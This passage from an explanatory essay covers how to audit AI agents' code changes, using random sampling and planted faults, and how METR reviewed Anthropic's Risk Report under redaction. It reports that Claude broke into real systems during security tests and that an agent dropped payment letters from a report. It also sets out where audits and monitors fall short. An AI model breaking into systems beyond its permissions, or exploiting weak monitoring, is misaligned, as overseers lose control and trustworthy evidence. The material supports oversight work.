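The calculation assumes that the engineer catches every fault. If she catches only 60% of them, the limit for a clean sample rises from 1% to 3/(0.6 × 300), or 1.7%. If she doesn't know about the tax rule either, she won't find the missing addresses, however large the sample. The sample also has to be random, which it won't be if teams choose which changes to submit. The result applies only to the conditions under which people approved those changes, so a new agent or a busier quarter requires a new sample.

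At half an hour per change, this audit would take 150 hours. An audit of that size is practical for learning about common faults but useless for very rare ones. To show that fewer than one change in 100,000 would cause a disaster, the company would need to check 300,000 changes and find none that would.

A clean audit doesn't prove that the reviewers were careful. If an agent wrote nearly perfect code for three months, its changes would pass the audit even if the reviewers had approved them all without reading them.

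### Planting faults

To test the reviewers themselves, a company can plant known faults in some of the changes they receive. Suppose it plants 20, and the reviewers catch 12 of them while also finding 30 real faults. They caught 60% of the planted faults, so if they are equally good at finding real ones,

total real faults = 30 / (12/20) = 50

and about 20 real faults remain.

With only 20 planted faults, this estimate is very rough. A reviewer team that catches 12 of 20 could have a true catch rate from about 36% to 81%, so between 7 and 53 faults could remain. Planting more faults narrows the range but takes more of the reviewers' time.

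The more serious assumption is that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. If the company plants obvious slips and the reviewers catch only 40% of real faults, the 30 they reported come from a total of 75, and 45 remain. Restoring old bugs that once reached customers is probably better than inventing new ones, though an agent may make mistakes that people never made. The company also can't plant a missing requirement that nobody there has thought of. All 30 reported faults have to be real, since false alarms would inflate the estimate.

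Reviewers may look harder if they know a test is under way, or if the planted faults make problems noticeably more common than usual. Their measured catch rate would then be higher than their everyday one. Someone must also remove every planted fault before the code goes into use, and reviewers may resent tests they see as traps. Telling them that tests will happen, but not when, would probably reduce the resentment.

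Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was a test of this kind, and the same method would work for business analysis. A company could remove the unpaid invoices from a finished report, as the agent did with the payment letters, and see whether the manager who approves reports asks where they went.

### When the public can't see the evidence

An outside organisation can check work that a company would otherwise approve itself, but it needs the same five things as any other reviewer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. The safeguards it lists include the review of pull requests.

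In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, with access to Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

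Only an outsider with access could have given the public that last finding. Readers now know that the published evidence was too flattering, although they can't see the examples and have to trust METR's reading of them. METR acknowledged that its review was "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on Anthropic's report, so the reviewers could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence in it but could not discover what Anthropic had left out. METR was also not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. Anthropic did neither, and METR's conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review of the text.

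METR had much better access in November, when Anthropic shared the private report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public, however, could check less of this work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second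 outside group with the same access could show how clearly the evidence supports METR's interpretation.

Preparing for an outside check can reveal mistakes. In July, Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests, and the agent found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them.

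Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. The known incidents tested the search as planted faults would, but catching four out of four is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 47%. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, so finding them again is weak evidence that it would catch a different kind of incident.
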